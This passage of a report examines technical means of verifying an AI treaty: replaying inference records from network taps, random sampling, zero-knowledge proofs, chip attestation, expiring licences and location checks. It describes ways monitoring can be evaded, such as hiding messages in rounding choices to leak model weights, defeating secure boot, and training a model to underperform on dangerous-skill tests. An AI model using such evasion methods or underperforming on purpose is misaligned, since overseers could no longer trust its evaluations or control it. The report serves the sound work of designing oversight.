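Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, with the parts costing less than the labour. They also calculated the storage needed for a data centre with 100,000 GPUs, each producing 2,000 tokens a second. If every token travelled in its own 200-byte message, the prover would have to store about 1,260 petabytes a year (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). Hard drives to hold this would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. This estimate is deliberately pessimistic, because compression and longer messages would shrink the data considerably. However, the two estimates cover only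 a demonstration device and hard drives, not the auditing environments, the guards or the installation of taps across a country.

### How many records should the verifier check?

If a fraction *p* of the records is false and the verifier checks *n* of them at random, then

detection probability = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Each check misses the false records with probability 1 − *p*, and all *n* checks miss them with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If 1% of the records are false, 300 checks find at least one with a probability of 95.1%. The total number of records hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample, so a verifier needs no more checks for a billion records than for a million. Cankaya gives these values:

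| Records checked | Chance of detection if 1% are false | Chance of detection if 0.1% are false |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 95.1% | 25.9% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63.2% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95.0% |

The formula assumes that the prover cannot predict or influence which records the verifier picks, and that checking a false record always detects it. If checks detected only half of the false records examined, the chance of finding at least one with 300 checks and 1% false records would fall from 95% to 78%. The records also have to cover all the work, since no sample can include a job that never appeared on a monitored cable.

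Even a small percentage of false records could conceal many forbidden requests. Cankaya gives the example of a fleet of 200,000 GPUs that answers about 17 billion requests a day. If 3,000 checks found no false records, the verifier could be only 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of the records were false, so up to 17 million requests a day could still be forbidden ones. That might be tolerable under a limit on total computing, but not under a ban on helping anyone build a biological weapon, where a single conversation could matter. Sampling works best against cheating that is large or prolonged. With 300 checks a day, a state that falsified 0.1% of its records every day would have a 26% chance of being caught on any given day and a 95% chance of being caught within ten days.

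### Will the same calculation give the same answer?

Replay is simple if an honest calculation always gives the same result, but on AI chips it often appears not to. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, gave a language model the same input 1,000 times. The software was set to choose the highest-scoring token at every step, so there was no deliberate randomness, but the model still produced 80 different outputs.

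The cause is rounding. If a computer that keeps only three digits adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But if it first adds the two small numbers to get 0.8, and then adds 100, it rounds 100.8 to 101. AI chips keep more digits, but they add up enormous numbers of values in parallel, and the order of addition can change with the *batch size*, the number of requests that the chip handles together. A busy server may therefore give a slightly different result from a quiet one. If two possible next tokens have almost equal scores, the difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then diverge.

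If the verifier has to accept small deviations as rounding errors, a dishonest prover can encode a hidden message in its choice among the acceptable answers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this could leak about 0.1 bits per token even with careful statistical checks. At full use, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs could leak about 40 million bits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. They consider this by far the largest remaining leak in their gateway.

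DiFR allows for differences between the original run and the replay, and measures their size. To choose each token, a language model gives every candidate a score, and the software adds random noise to each score and picks the candidate with the highest total. If the prover and verifier use the same random seed, they add the same noise. The verifier can then work out which token should have been picked and how far the recorded token's total fell below the highest. Rounding errors produce rare, small gaps, but a different model produces more and larger ones. Karvonen and colleagues found that over 98% of tokens matched exactly. From 300 tokens, they could distinguish the original model almost perfectly from a copy made cheaper to run by rounding its weights to 4 bits.

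The test was less sensitive when the two sides used different types of GPU. For one model, the differences that arise between GPU types even without cheating were large enough to mask a small change in the amount of noise added. DiFR is good at showing that the prover ran roughly the right model, but it leaves the prover some of the freedom needed to hide a message.

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, argues that most of the apparent randomness comes from missing information about how the computation was run. In tests on several Nvidia GPUs, repeated runs gave bit-for-bit identical results when they used the same GPU model, software versions, number format, division of work between chips and batch size. Two separate GPUs of the same model also gave identical results. The only truly random results came from certain software routines for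 compressed AI models, which add the results of parallel calculations in whatever order they finish.

Of the conditions on that list, only the batch size normally changes while the system runs, and the prover could record it as one number for each pass through the model. Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates the rounding of four Nvidia GPU types on an ordinary processor, and used it to reproduce a full pass through Qwen 3 4B, a small language model, bit for bit. The auditing environment would therefore not need the same GPUs as the prover. The program is a proof of concept, though, and nobody has made it fast enough for routine use.

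Two papers report related results for other kinds of AI system. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) tested software that turns text into lists of numbers, and also found that repeated runs were identical but results changed with batch size. In one compressed format, the result also depended on the content of the other inputs in the batch, so the prover would have to keep the whole batch, not just a record of its size. Cankaya's design allows this. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) avoids the problem by calculating with whole numbers, whose sum is the same in any order. It obtained identical bits on a CPU and a GPU, but does not claim to be faster than ordinary optimised software.

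Karvonen and colleagues expect statistical tests to remain necessary because real services use many kinds of hardware and software. That is a fair assumption when a customer is checking a cloud company, because the customer cannot demand detailed records, but a treaty could require them. Exact replay therefore looks achievable for inference under a treaty, if states accept the record-keeping and avoid the few routines that are truly random.

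### Testing what is in memory

*Memory challenges* could add evidence that the taps do not normally capture. At an unpredictable moment, the verifier asks a server for a random part of the data it should be holding, and times the answer. Ordinary working memory responds in about 100 nanoseconds, while even very fast solid-state drives take several microseconds. Fetching the data from another server also takes longer. A slow answer therefore suggests that the data was not in the server's working memory.

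The verifier can also use this method to clear a machine, by filling all its memory with random data that cannot be compressed and then asking for pieces of it. If the machine returns them correctly and on time, it has no room left for a hidden model. Cankaya estimates that this would take tens of minutes for the working memory of a whole unit of chips, and hours for its drives. Normal work would have to stop during the process.

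Cankaya knows of no demonstration in which a network probe told one server's working memory from another's, and treats memory challenges as an optional addition to the taps.

### What exists only on paper

Many of the parts are already in commercial use. The German stock exchange, for example, uses 60 devices in Frankfurt to copy and timestamp its network traffic. Other researchers have built filters that remove hidden messages from traffic at 100 billion bits per second. But nobody has built the complete gateway. Cankaya and colleagues tested a simulation that handled about 39 million bits per second, and they say the design still needs to be tested in hardware and attacked by security specialists.

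*High-speed optical tapping* is unproven on the connections between AI chips. These carry 53 to 112 billion signals per second, and Amodo is investigating whether passive splitters would work reliably on them in realistic conditions. If the splitters work, inspectors could take random samples of the traffic inside a cluster. Otherwise, the system may have to rely on the slower cables that connect the cluster to the outside.

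The design also needs *traffic that can be fully explained*. In principle, the auditing environment should be able to derive almost all of a unit's output from its input. But the cables also carry logins, file transfers and maintenance data, and nobody has published a good account of how much of each. Operating systems can divide the same data into packets differently between runs. The prover can store the packets instead of recreating them, but that does not show where their content came from. Data that no replay can reproduce, such as temperature readings, could carry hidden messages, so the parties would need to limit it.

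*Monitoring of training* is less advanced than monitoring of inference. The chips in a training run constantly exchange large amounts of data, so either the monitored unit has to include the whole cluster or the taps have to handle the fast internal connections. Each step also depends on all the steps before it. A reader of Cankaya's draft objected that this rules out random checks that need little computation. Saved checkpoints partly solve this, because a replay can start from one of them, as in Shavit's scheme. But each checkpoint may take up terabytes, and an exact replay would require every part of the training software to behave identically. Cankaya suggests starting with inference and auditing finished models until training can be verified. That order suits a treaty on the use of AI better than it suits the MIRI draft, whose main limits apply to training. For the MIRI limits, the system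 would at first be most useful in data centres that claim to do no training, where inference records could show that the chips had little time for anything else.

*Leakage to the verifier* may be the hardest problem to solve to a government's satisfaction. Cankaya thinks it is realistic to limit secret communication from the monitored servers to less than a few thousand bits per second, which is too slow to be of much use to a cheating prover. The auditing environment needs a much stricter standard, because the verifier's own programmable computers process the prover's weights and customer data there. Even a few bits could matter. For example, a malicious device could leak one bit to the verifier by deliberately reporting a fault, so the parties would need to agree on how many faults to tolerate.

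An auditing environment might fill only three server racks, so it would be easier to guard than a data centre. But putting one in every data centre creates many places where secrets could escape, and sharing a few between data centres means moving secret data out of the buildings where it was produced. Cankaya leaves the choice between these options open. Zero-knowledge proofs could remove the need for an auditing environment if they become efficient enough.

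## Could zero-knowledge proofs replace inspectors?

Zero-knowledge proofs could not replace inspectors, but they might one day replace the auditing environment, the room where inspectors' computers read a data centre's records. In Cankaya's design, the prover's weights and customer data have to enter this room, which contains a rival's computers. With a zero-knowledge proof, this information would stay on the prover's machines, and the verifier would receive a small file and check it with arithmetic. Cankaya calls this a "tentative plan B", in case the proofs mature. The treaty would still need the network taps, because a proof about a record does not show that the record is genuine.

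### From a model to a provable statement

A language model computes its answer through a long, fixed series of additions, multiplications and a few other functions. Cryptographers write this series as a *circuit*, a list of equations linking each intermediate number to earlier ones. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) makes the circuit, prompt and answer public but keeps the weights and intermediate numbers secret. The prover commits to the weights, then claims to know weights that match this commitment and turn the prompt into the answer.

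Most of a language model's computation is matrix multiplication, in which each entry of the result is a long sum of products. The *sumcheck protocol* lets a verifier check such a sum without seeing its terms. Suppose the prover has committed to four secret numbers, 3, 5, 2 and 7, and claims that they add up to 17.

1. Both sides treat the numbers as the values of a function g(x, y) at (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). Here g(x, y) = 3 − x + 2y + 3xy, but only the prover knows this.
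2. The prover adds g(x, 0) and g(x, 1) and sends the result, 8 + x. The verifier sets x to 0 and then to 1, and checks that 8 + 9 = 17.
3. The verifier picks a random x, say 4, for which 8 + x is 12. The prover sends g(4, y) = −1 + 14y, and the verifier checks that −1 + 13 = 12.
4. The verifier picks a random y, say 3, which gives 41. The prover uses the commitment to prove that g(4, 3) really is 41.

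A prover who claimed a total of 18 would have to send a false line in step 2, which could cross the true line at one point at most. The lie would go undetected in that step only if the verifier happened to pick that point. Real systems choose from about 2²⁵⁵ numbers, so this practically never happens. A sum of a million terms takes only 20 rounds. The lines in this example reveal something about the four numbers, so real systems hide the lines behind random masks.

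Functions such as exponentials are harder to express as sums. For these, both sides use a public table of inputs and their correct outputs, and the prover shows that every pair it used is in the table. This is slow. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found in *zkLLMPoT* that one such function, softmax, accounted for 56–64% of the proving time for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights.

### Did this model produce this answer?

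Much of the research on this question addresses commercial fraud in which a company charges for a large model and secretly serves a cheaper one. *zkGPT*, by Qu, Sun and colleagues, and *NanoZK* (2026) both cite this fraud as their motivation. Under a treaty, the same kind of proof could show that an answer came from a model on the approved list.

In 2024, zkLLM took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 GPU to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. An ordinary pass takes about two operations per parameter per token:

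2 × (13 × 10⁹) × 2,048 ≈ 5.3 × 10¹³ FLOP.

If the A100 performs 1.5 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, roughly half its advertised maximum, the pass takes about 0.35 seconds without a proof. The proof therefore took about 2,300 times as long as the pass itself.

This ratio depends heavily on the assumed speed. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, November 2026) measured a ratio of only 249 for one layer of a 7-billion-parameter model. But its figures imply that running the layer without a proof took 0.19 seconds, about 30 times longer than the formula above would give. The proof was not faster than the 2024 one. At 47.8 seconds per layer, proving all 32 layers would take about 25 minutes, nearly twice zkLLM's reported time for the larger model.

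Newer systems can prove a whole generated answer at once. Xia and colleagues report that one of them, DeepProve, proves 86 to 174 tokens a minute, but only for models with 124 to 270 million parameters. The company Attestable claims to prove 53 tokens a second for a model with 31 billion parameters on a single H100. That would be about twenty times faster per token than zkLLM, with a larger model but also a newer chip. Attestable's figure comes from its blog, not a peer-reviewed paper, and a government would need independent confirmation before relying on it.

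### Did these weights come from this training run?

A proof of training could show that the prover started from certain weights, used only the committed data and followed a stated procedure. Since the procedure determines the number of operations, the same proof could show that training this model stayed below a compute cap. This would be the most useful kind of proof for the MIRI draft, but it is the hardest to produce because a large run has a great many steps, each of which includes a pass through the model, a calculation of how each weight should change, and the update itself.

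*zkDL* (2023) claims to be the first zero-knowledge proof of deep-learning training. Its developers' project page at the University of Waterloo, *Zero-knowledge Deep Learning*, gives a proving time of about one minute per update for a network with 10 million weights. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) introduced Kaizen, which proves each step of training on a committed dataset, however many steps there are. Liang and colleagues cite a proving time of 882 seconds per step for an image-recognition network, also with about 10 million weights.

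Researchers have produced proofs for larger models by proving only *fine-tuning* (further training of an existing model) with a method called LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on. VeriLoRA can prove one fine-tuning step for a model with 13 billion parameters. In Xia and colleagues' measurements on a 7-billion-parameter model, proving a step took 5,000 to 11,100 times as long as running it without a proof. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reports proving times of 17 to 31 seconds per step. Its method combines the proofs of all the steps into one certificate, which a verifier can check in under 200 milliseconds. Xia and colleagues could not find the size of the model behind those figures, so the speed is hard to interpret.

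None of this comes close to proving the full training of a leading model. Baker and colleagues estimated that a proof would multiply the computation needed for training by about 500,000. At that ratio, proving a 30-day run on the same chips would take about 41,000 years.

### Did the committed model get this score?

Despite its name, which stands for a zero-knowledge proof of training for large language models, zkLLMPoT does not prove how anyone trained a model. It proves how well the finished model did on a test. Liang and colleagues designed the order of events to prevent cheating:

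1. The auditor decides how to calculate the score and which scores are acceptable.
2. The developer commits to the circuit and the weights.
3. Only then does the auditor choose the test texts and send them to the developer.
4. The developer runs the model on them and proves the score.

The developer cannot train the model for the test, because the weights are fixed before the developer sees the questions. But the developer sees them afterwards, so a treaty body would need new questions for each model.

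| Claim | System | Largest model | Time to prove | Time to check | Size of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| This model gave this answer | zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion weights | 803 s for 2,048 tokens | 1–3 s | Under 200 kB |
| Training produced these weights | Kaizen (2024) | 10 million | 882 s per step | 0.13 s | 1.6 MB |
| Fine-tuning produced this add-on | VeriLoRA (2026) | 13 billion | 327 s per step of 2,048 tokens | 47 s | Not given |
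| This model got this score | zkLLMPoT (October 2026) | 13 billion | 131 s for 512 tokens | Under 0.5 s | 17–20 MB for 1.1–1.5 billion weights |

The times in the table come from different machines and settings, so they are only roughly comparable. The zkLLMPoT time is an estimate, not a measurement of one complete proof for a real 13-billion-parameter model. Liang and colleagues timed the main operations separately on artificial data, added up the results, and estimated some of the figures for larger models from smaller measurements.

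Even so, proving a score clearly takes much less computation than proving a training run. It involves only forward passes through the finished model, so the amount of computation doesn't depend on how long training took. A test of 1,000 texts of 512 tokens each would take about 36 hours on one A100 at the stated speed. The developer also has to commit to the weights, which took 124 to 142 seconds per billion weights. For a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion, this would take roughly a day on one GPU, if the trend continued and the GPU had enough memory.

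Proving only the score takes less work, but it shows nothing about the model's history. The developer could have used forbidden data, or a hundred times the permitted computation, and the proof would still be valid. A proof of the score therefore suits a treaty that requires evaluation results or keeps a list of approved models, but it cannot enforce a cap on training. It would work best with proofs of inference that use the same commitment, because together they would show that the model in use is the one that passed the test.

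Some tests of an AI model can't be done by calculation alone. A biologist may have to judge whether the model's instructions would work, or a laboratory may have to try them. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) proves that no general zero-knowledge method exists for checks that depend on outside answers like these.

The reasoning resembles the case of a company that claims to have a secret molecule that passes all of a laboratory's tests. If the verifier never asks the laboratory about the molecule, it cannot tell whether the company invented the results. But to ask, it has to name the molecule, which reveals the secret. The mathematical proof treats the laboratory's answers as independent random bits, so it does not rule out a private check in every real case.

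Chiesa and colleagues also offer a solution. If the biologist or laboratory digitally signs each answer, the company can prove in zero knowledge that it holds genuine signed answers supporting its claim. Both sides then have to trust the signer, who also sees the secret material. For a test of biological weapons skills, this could mean finding an expert whom the United States and China would both allow to read the answers, and who would do much of an inspector's job.

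### Rounding, secret designs and cost

The proofs use whole numbers and exact arithmetic, whereas AI chips normally use floating-point numbers and round after almost every operation. Existing systems therefore convert the model to whole numbers and prove a calculation that differs slightly from the one the chips performed. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (June 2026), consider this acceptable for inference but not for training, where the aim is to prove what the chips did. To rely on a proof of a test score, the parties would also have to make sure the converted copy behaves like the model customers use.

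Secrecy is also incomplete. These systems hide the weights but publish the circuit, which reveals the model's *architecture*, such as the number and size of its layers. Many companies treat this as a trade secret. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that proofs of training also reveal the training procedure, because the verifier needs it to check the proof. Developers may object to this more than to revealing the answer to one prompt.

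Generating the proofs also takes a lot of computation and memory. Xia and colleagues attribute this mainly to the size of the numbers and the amount of data. AI chips are fast at multiplying 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, but many proof systems use numbers about 256 bits long. The prover also has to account for every intermediate result. For one fine-tuning step of a 7-billion-parameter model, this takes about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total. An 80-gigabyte GPU can handle this only because the program processes one layer at a time.

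Faster hardware will probably speed up proofs, but by less than the headline figures. One design that Xia and colleagues reviewed makes sumcheck, one part of the proof, eight times faster, but the whole proof becomes only 1.3 to 1.6 times faster because other parts then become the bottleneck. They also tried four software improvements on zkLLM, and the total proving time went from 29.1 to 29.0 seconds. Only three of the 20 hardware designs they reviewed had been tested on AI models or circuits, and none on a language model.

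### Proving a sample

Checking only a random sample, as in the replay scheme, would reduce the computation needed for proofs much more than a better chip would. For the fleet of 200,000 GPUs that answers 17 billion requests a day, proving every answer at a 2,300-fold overhead would require 460 million more GPUs. Proving 3,000 randomly chosen answers at 803 seconds each would occupy 28 GPUs for a day. If the fleet ran a much larger model and each proof took 50 times as long, the sample would occupy about 1,400 GPUs, or 0.7% of the fleet.

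Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want to apply the same idea to training. Before the run, the developer would commit to the data, the starting weights and a private description of the architecture and procedure. During the run, the chips would hash selected intermediate results at every step, and network taps would hash the traffic between servers. When an auditor challenged a step, the developer would repeat it and prove that the results matched both sets of hashes.

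This design also deals with the other two obstacles. The proof program would reproduce the chips' rounding, and it would read the architecture from the private description, so the public part would no longer reveal the architecture.

For a model with 405 billion parameters and a $100 million training budget, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the developer would pay an extra $2–10 million. Most of that would go toward making the calculations exactly repeatable. Storing the weights from just 100 steps would take 81 terabytes. The estimate excludes the cost of producing the proofs, so it is not directly comparable with the 500,000-fold overhead of proving everything.

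A treaty signed now could not rely on this design, which has not been built. The proposal gives an estimate of about 36 months for a proof of concept and lists 13 problems that researchers would have to solve. The design does not yet cover reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, or *mixture-of-experts* models, which use only some of their weights for each token. That excludes DeepSeek-V3 and a growing share of the most capable models.

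As with inference records, a sample gives weaker assurance than a complete proof. If a developer falsified only 100 of a million training steps, 300 challenges would have a 3% chance of finding a falsified step. Catching a developer who changes a few important steps would therefore require other evidence.

### What a valid proof cannot show

The most ambitious claim for zero-knowledge proofs is that rivals would no longer need to trust anyone else's hardware. Xia and colleagues make a version of this argument, in which anyone can check a proof on their own computer and the assurance comes from mathematics instead of a chip manufacturer. This is largely right for the narrow statement being proved. Liang and colleagues calculate that a false score has about a 1 in 2¹²⁷ chance of passing their protocol, assuming that the underlying cryptography holds.

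But errors in the software can make the proofs unreliable. In the version of zkLLM that Xia and colleagues modified for their experiments, the code did not tie the values of the weights to the claim, so a proof still passed after they changed the weights. Each state would need its own experts to examine the software. The cryptography might also become insecure while the treaty is still in force. *NanoZK* warns that its commitment scheme would not withstand a quantum computer, and the schemes in zkLLM and zkLLMPoT rely on the same mathematical problem. Proofs based on hashes are thought to be safer, though they tend to be larger.

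A larger gap is that a proof covers only the computation the prover was asked to prove. A state could supply perfect proofs for ten data centres and train a forbidden model in an eleventh. Finding that building would take satellites, intelligence agencies and inspectors. Even inside a declared data centre, a proof that one job was legal does not show that the chips did nothing else. Xia and colleagues add that a proof of correct inference does not establish that a large model ran, because some choices of weights reduce a nominally large model to a much smaller calculation. Inspectors therefore could not account for the chips' time from such proofs alone.

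The proof also doesn't show whether the test measures danger. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between showing that a program ran correctly and showing that it does what people wanted. Liang and colleagues warn against reading their certificate as a general guarantee of safety.

A proof also doesn't solve the problem of elicitation. If a developer has trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, the proof will certify the refusals, but someone who later obtained the weights could train them away. To guard against this, the treaty could require developers to fine-tune a copy of the model on the dangerous task before the test. VeriLoRA and similar systems might eventually prove that a developer had carried out the required fine-tuning. Experts would still have to decide whether it was enough to bring out the ability.

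## Could AI chips enforce the rules themselves?

AI chips could enforce some treaty rules, but only with security hardware that leading chips do not yet have. A reporting chip produces signed evidence about its software, its work or its location, and people decide how to respond. A locked chip stops working, or stops doing certain jobs, unless it has permission. Recent Nvidia chips can already do basic reporting. Locks that could withstand a government determined to remove them exist only as designs.

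### How a chip reports on itself

Reporting usually relies on a *trusted execution environment*, a protected part of a processor whose contents other software on the machine cannot read or change. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe how such hardware can support claims about AI training. Simplified, attestation works like this:

1. The manufacturer stores a private key in the chip's protected memory and lists the matching public key in a table.
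2. When the chip starts, a feature called *secure boot* checks that the manufacturer has signed the firmware, and loads nothing else.
3. The chip hashes the software as it loads and keeps a record of the hashes.
4. The verifier sends a fresh random number, so that the prover cannot reuse an old answer.
5. The chip signs the record and the number with its private key.
6. The verifier finds the public key in the table, checks the signature, and compares the hashes with those of approved software.

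This shows only what was loaded at the start. The company EQTY Lab extends the chain with a second key that signs any code or data loaded later for training. An auditor with the complete logs can check them against the signatures.

The manufacturer usually supplies the table of public keys. A dishonest manufacturer could list a key that belongs to no real chip and sign false reports with the matching private key. A Chinese inspector checking Nvidia chips would rely on an American company's list. Petrie and Aarne suggest that every state monitoring the factory should publish its own table, so that outsiders can look for differences.

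Attestation also leaves the owner free to run other software without any reporting. The owner has physical access to the chip too, and on some devices, interfering with the power supply during the signature check can make the chip accept unsigned firmware. When Petrie and Aarne wrote, Nvidia did not claim that its version could resist sophisticated physical tampering. The wider security record is also poor. Baker and colleagues cite a graduate student who used a laptop in 2020 to break an Intel security module with a high security certification, and 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in the relevant Intel and AMD technologies. Petrie and Aarne think this level of security may be enough for domestic regulation, where a company would struggle to hide a major effort to defeat it. For agreements between states, they would add seals, extra sensors and intelligence work.

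### A second processor in a sealed box

The most developed design for a chip that can both report and enforce is the *flexible hardware-enabled guarantee*, or flexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), written for the British government research agency ARIA, proposes sealing each AI chip, or a group of them, in a tamper-proof enclosure with a *guarantee processor*. This small second processor would sit between the AI chip and the outside world, with access to all data and instructions passing in either direction.

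Guarantee processors would count training computation by attaching signed receipts to intermediate results. Suppose three groups of chips contribute 3 × 10²³, 4 × 10²³ and 2 × 10²³ FLOP to a model. Their processors add these up to 9 × 10²³ and issue a final receipt showing only that the total is below 10²⁴. The verifier learns that the model is under the MIRI draft's limit, but not by how much. The receipts have to follow each result from chip to chip, or the processors might count some work twice and miss other work.

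The same processor could also block any operation that would take a training run over the limit. It could halt training when a model scored too high on a test of dangerous skills, although a developer might train the model to do badly on the test. It could encrypt finished weights so that only approved chips with the required safeguards could run them. That would suit a treaty that restricts how models are used, which a cap on training cannot do.

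Petrie and colleagues leave open who would set the rules, which could be anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states that must jointly approve each change. The processor might require a firmware update every three months and block the chip if none arrived. They also describe a milder arrangement in which an owner locks its own chips to a rule for a fixed period and cannot unlock them early. If each state renewed its commitment well before the old one ran out, a missing renewal would give the others some warning.

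A guarantee processor, like a human inspector, can't always detect the purpose of a calculation, such as whether someone is searching for security flaws to repair them or to exploit them. Developers might also combine several models, each below the limit, into a more capable system, so the limits would need a safety margin. And a state with its own chip factories could leave the agreement by making chips without guarantee processors.

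### Licences that expire

A remote "stop" command is unreliable because the chip's owner controls the cables and can block it. Petrie and colleagues therefore propose that the chip require a signed licence with an expiry date. The authority can then stop the chip by not renewing the licence. An owner who blocks messages also blocks the renewal, so the chip shuts down when its licence expires.

A licence could cover all use of a chip or only large training runs. The chip could require a signature from any one of several governments, from a majority, or from all of them. To limit the signers' power, a chip without a valid licence could still do a basic set of permitted work, such as running a model already approved as safe. Making that list permanent is risky, because people may discover years later that an approved model is dangerous.

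Baker and colleagues describe a version in which a few of the prover's own chips would issue the licences, and the verifier would monitor everything that went in and out of those chips. The verifier would learn of every licence but could not refuse any.

### Limits on the links between chips

Large training runs need thousands of chips that exchange data quickly, so another kind of lock restricts which chips may communicate. In Petrie and Aarne's protocol, the operator declares the network in advance, and each guarantee processor encrypts its output so that only approved chips can read it. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all the traffic on an H100's fastest links would take computing power equal to about 3% of the chip's own.

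The speed of the links leaving a group of chips matters as much as the group's size. Suppose two groups train one model with 100 billion weights and, after each step, exchange a two-byte update for every weight, a total of 200 gigabytes. At 900 gigabytes per second, the speed of an H100's fastest links, each exchange takes about 0.2 seconds. Over a connection limited to one gigabit per second, it takes 27 minutes, so the exchanges alone would take five years in a run with 100,000 steps. Training methods that exchange less data would weaken the limit, which is one reason the MIRI draft restricts research on them.

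Small groups of chips with slow outside links could stay exempt from other checks. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues that licences and fixed groups of chips are each worth developing without waiting for a complete flexHEG.

### Three signatures a week

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed a simpler lock in January 2025. Industrial AI hardware, but not consumer devices, would contain a trusted chip that lets it run only if it receives a signature each week from each of three major international bodies, at least one of which has no military ties. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) wrote that he would turn to this only if legal liability for harm from AI proved too weak.

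Each week, the three bodies sign a short message that names the following week, and publish their signatures. Data centres pass the signatures to their hardware, which checks them against three stored public keys and, if they are valid, runs for another week. The message does not name any device, so the same signatures work in Texas and in Shanghai.

Suppose C sees signs of danger and does not sign for week 11, but A and B do. Two signatures are not enough, so the hardware stops everywhere when week 10 ends, including in the countries that support C. A and B cannot forge C's signature, and C cannot restart the machines without theirs.

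The number of signatures required is a choice, and requiring all three makes it more likely that a required signature will be missing. The last column below is based on the assumption that each body independently fails to deliver its signature in 1% of weeks, because of a technical fault or a bureaucratic delay.

| Signatures required | Refusals needed to stop the hardware | Stolen keys needed to defeat a stop by all three | Chance of an accidental stop each week |
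|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 1 | 3 | 3% |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 | 0.03% |
| 1 of 3 | 3 | 1 | 0.0001% |

With a 3% chance of an accidental shutdown each week, the world's large data centres would shut down by accident about three times in two years. The bodies could avoid most of these shutdowns by signing several weeks ahead, but a deliberate pause would then take weeks longer to begin.

Buterin wants to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years at a critical moment. A training run that would have taken a month using all of that computing power would take ten months with 10% of it and more than eight years with 1%. Both figures assume someone could combine all the remaining chips, which is unlikely.

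Because the signatures apply to every device, nobody could use them to shut down one rival and spare the rest, but the bodies also couldn't stop a single cheat without stopping everyone. A licence for a named developer can single out the offender, but whoever holds that power might abuse it. Both systems need a reliable clock in each device, because an owner who could slow the clock could make one week's permission last for months.

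### Finding a chip with the speed of light

A location check measures how long a chip takes to answer. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the usual method, in which a "landmark" server at a known place sends a signal and the chip replies with its signed identity. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so

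maximum distance = 300 km per millisecond × round-trip time ÷ 2.

If a chip answers a server in Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,500 kilometres away. It can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres away, because a signal would take at least 17 milliseconds to get there and back, and in practice 25 or more, since light travels about a third slower in optical fibre.

A slow reply doesn't show that a chip is far away, because congestion or an indirect route can delay any signal. An owner can therefore make a chip seem farther away than it is, but can't make it seem closer unless someone extracts its key and uses it to answer from another machine. Petrie and colleagues expect the method usually to identify only the country, though a nearby landmark could give a much more precise location. Under a treaty, the method could help to confirm a register of chips, but it would not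 reveal what the chips were computing.

A lock can use the same measurement to let a chip work only near an approved landmark. Whoever ran the landmarks could then disable chips by not responding to their requests. Petrie and colleagues suggest reducing this danger by making the requests anonymous and having several states run the landmarks.

The United States is close to requiring some form of chip tracking, though for export control rather than a treaty. Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). In early December 2026, Maggie Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* cited unnamed sources who said congressional leaders had agreed to include the act in the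 final version of the annual defence bill. Both houses still had to pass that bill.

The act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. It does not necessarily require anything inside the chip. According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), the text also accepts inspections and sworn statements. The act would not let anyone switch off a smuggled chip. Bill Foster, one of its sponsors, plans a stricter bill in 2027 that would go beyond reporting and require advanced processors to verify a licence before connecting.

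Nvidia has introduced its own tracking. In December 2025, TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* described an optional program that tracked chips using their security features and signal delays to Nvidia's servers. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that some overseas cloud companies would have to use its tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence, so that US officials could audit where their chips were. The tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. That is only a small part of the total, since Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-centre GPUs in 2023 alone. Nvidia had not disclosed any penalty for customers who fail to comply, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines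 attached*.

### Trusting a rival's silicon

In 2025, China's top cybersecurity regulator questioned Nvidia about whether such features could be *backdoors*, hidden functions that would give the United States access to Chinese systems. Nvidia denied it and rejected the idea of building kill switches into its chips. Any treaty that relies on locked chips would face a similar difficulty, because a licence that a foreign body can decline to renew is a kill switch, even if many governments share control of it. To join, China would have to openly accept the kind of function it suspected Nvidia of hiding.

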